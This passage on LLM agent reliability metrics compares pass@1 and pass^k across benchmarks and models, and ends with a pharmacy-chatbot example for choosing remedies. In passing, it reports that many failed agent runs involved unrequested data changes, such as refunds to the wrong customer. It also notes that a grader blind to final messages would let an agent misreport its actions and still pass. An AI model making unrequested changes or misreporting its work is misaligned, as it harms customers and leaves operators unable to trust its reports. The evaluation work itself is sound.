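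The published pass^20 raises each task's observed success rate to the power 20, so a task solved in 19 of 20 attempts still counts as 0.36. Kimi-K3 scores 17.60% this way, although it solved only 68 tasks (13.4%) on every attempt. Claude Opus 5's score is exactly 241 out of 507, which suggests that it counts only tasks solved on every attempt. It is therefore fairer to compare how many tasks each model solved on every attempt.

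GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra's pass^20 is only 11 points lower than its pass@1, while Kimi-K3's is 40 points lower. A task with success rate p contributes p to pass@1 and p^20 to pass^20. The two are equal when p is 0 or 1, but at p = 0.5 the task contributes 0.5 to pass@1 and about a millionth to pass^20. The drop can therefore be small only if most tasks have success rates near 0 or 1. GPT-6 Astra always solved 231 tasks and never solved 147, which together make up three quarters of the benchmark. Its whole drop comes from the other 129 tasks, which it solved about half the time.

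Kimi-K3 would complete more tasks if a company could check each attempt and retry the failures. But the benchmark restores the database before each attempt, and a company can't always undo a refund to the wrong customer. In 43% of a sample of failed attempts by 12 models, the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for. Many failures were also hard to spot, because in 81% of the sample the agent had used a tool that changes data and had ended the conversation normally. If a company has no dependable check, GPT-6 Astra is the better choice, provided the company can identify the tasks that Astra fails and give them to someone else.

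These are finished commercial and open models working with tools, so the results don't show how reliable a model is straight after SFT. The program also doesn't check the agent's final message on 477 of the 507 tasks, so an agent could make the right change, misreport it to the customer and still pass.

### Whether reliability rises with capability

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) suggests that models able to solve similar shares of tasks can differ widely in how consistently they solve them. Each of its 19 models ran 467 tasks five times. Every model solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when all five runs had to succeed (pass^5) than on a single run (pass@1), while GPT-5.4 mini scored 26.3 points lower. On the software tasks of Raghavendra and colleagues, Claude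 Opus 4.7 kept 70% of its single-try score when all three tries had to pass, and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 46%.

Rabanser and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion from 15 models released over about two years. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The disagreement is partly because their measure counts repeated failure as consistency, which pass^5 does not.

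Task difficulty probably matters too. As models improve, they may solve a task sometimes before they solve it every time, so a strong model can look unreliable on a hard benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of 66 tasks in its first recorded run. Sediqin and colleagues found that it failed 21 of those 43 tasks in at least one of its five runs.

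Five runs are not many, though. A task with a 90% success rate passes all five 59% of the time. When Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 professional tasks, results for 25.3% of them varied between pass, partial credit and fail. In a second round on 50 of those tasks, with the same settings, results for 46.0% varied. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, so conditions may have changed between the rounds. A company that depends on a hosted model has good reason to repeat its tests periodically.

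### Reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues tested each task with five paraphrases and found that sensitivity to wording varied widely between models. Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, which makes their trouble with paraphrases more surprising. The latest models had improved modestly.

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) found that rewording requests reduced the success rate of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash from 96.9% to 88.1%. Failures nearly quadrupled, from 5 to 19 per 160 attempts. Some of the new requests also contained irrelevant details or corrections, so they were more than paraphrases. The experiment used only 20 tasks, and the model is now old.

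A developer can test how the model handles differences in wording by using requests that real users wrote, including their spelling mistakes. Testing with clean prompts written by the development team is likely to overstate the success rate.

### Choosing a remedy

Suppose a pharmacy tests its chatbot on three kinds of question, drawing 64 answers to each question.

| Subject | pass@1 | pass@64 | What to try first |
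|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved this year | 2% | 9% | New information or a stronger model |
| Ibuprofen with common prescriptions | 60% | 99% | Selection or preference training |
| Doses of everyday painkillers | 99.9% | 100% | Targeted tests and a separate check |

Even a perfect selector choosing from 64 answers would find no good one for 91% of the questions about new drugs, and RLHF or DPO would have few good answers to reinforce. The pharmacy should first check whether a token limit or a faulty grader is causing the low score. If neither is, the model probably lacks the knowledge. The pharmacy could add each drug's leaflet to the prompt, fine-tune on new expert answers or switch to a stronger model. Until one of these works, the chatbot should refer questions about new drugs to a pharmacist.

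The model can already give a good answer to almost every question about ibuprofen, but it often doesn't. The pharmacy can choose between best-of-N and preference training based mainly on how many requests it expects.

Li and colleagues tested the training route on ThinkingBox-Bench. They trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning on 187 separate tasks, leaving out any it nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found almost no change in the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 tries, so the gain came mainly from solving the same tasks more often. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, though some of those changes are noise.

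The pharmacy's model gives excellent answers about painkiller doses on average, but one answer in a thousand recommends a dangerous amount. General preference training is a poor first choice because a thousand random pairs of answers would contain only about two dangerous ones. The pharmacy should search for questions that trigger the fault and sample more answers to each. If a few questions almost always get a dangerous answer, more sampling won't help, and the pharmacy needs to train on those questions or write fixed answers to them.

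If the fault instead appears occasionally on every question, a separate check on each reply can catch most cases. A filter that stops 90% of dangerous replies would cut them from 1,000 per million to 100. If it also blocks 1% of good replies, about 10,000 people per million will have to ask a pharmacist instead, which is probably an acceptable trade-off.

The chatbot's own confidence is a weak substitute for such a filter. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate than earlier models' was, but on general assistant tasks it is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.
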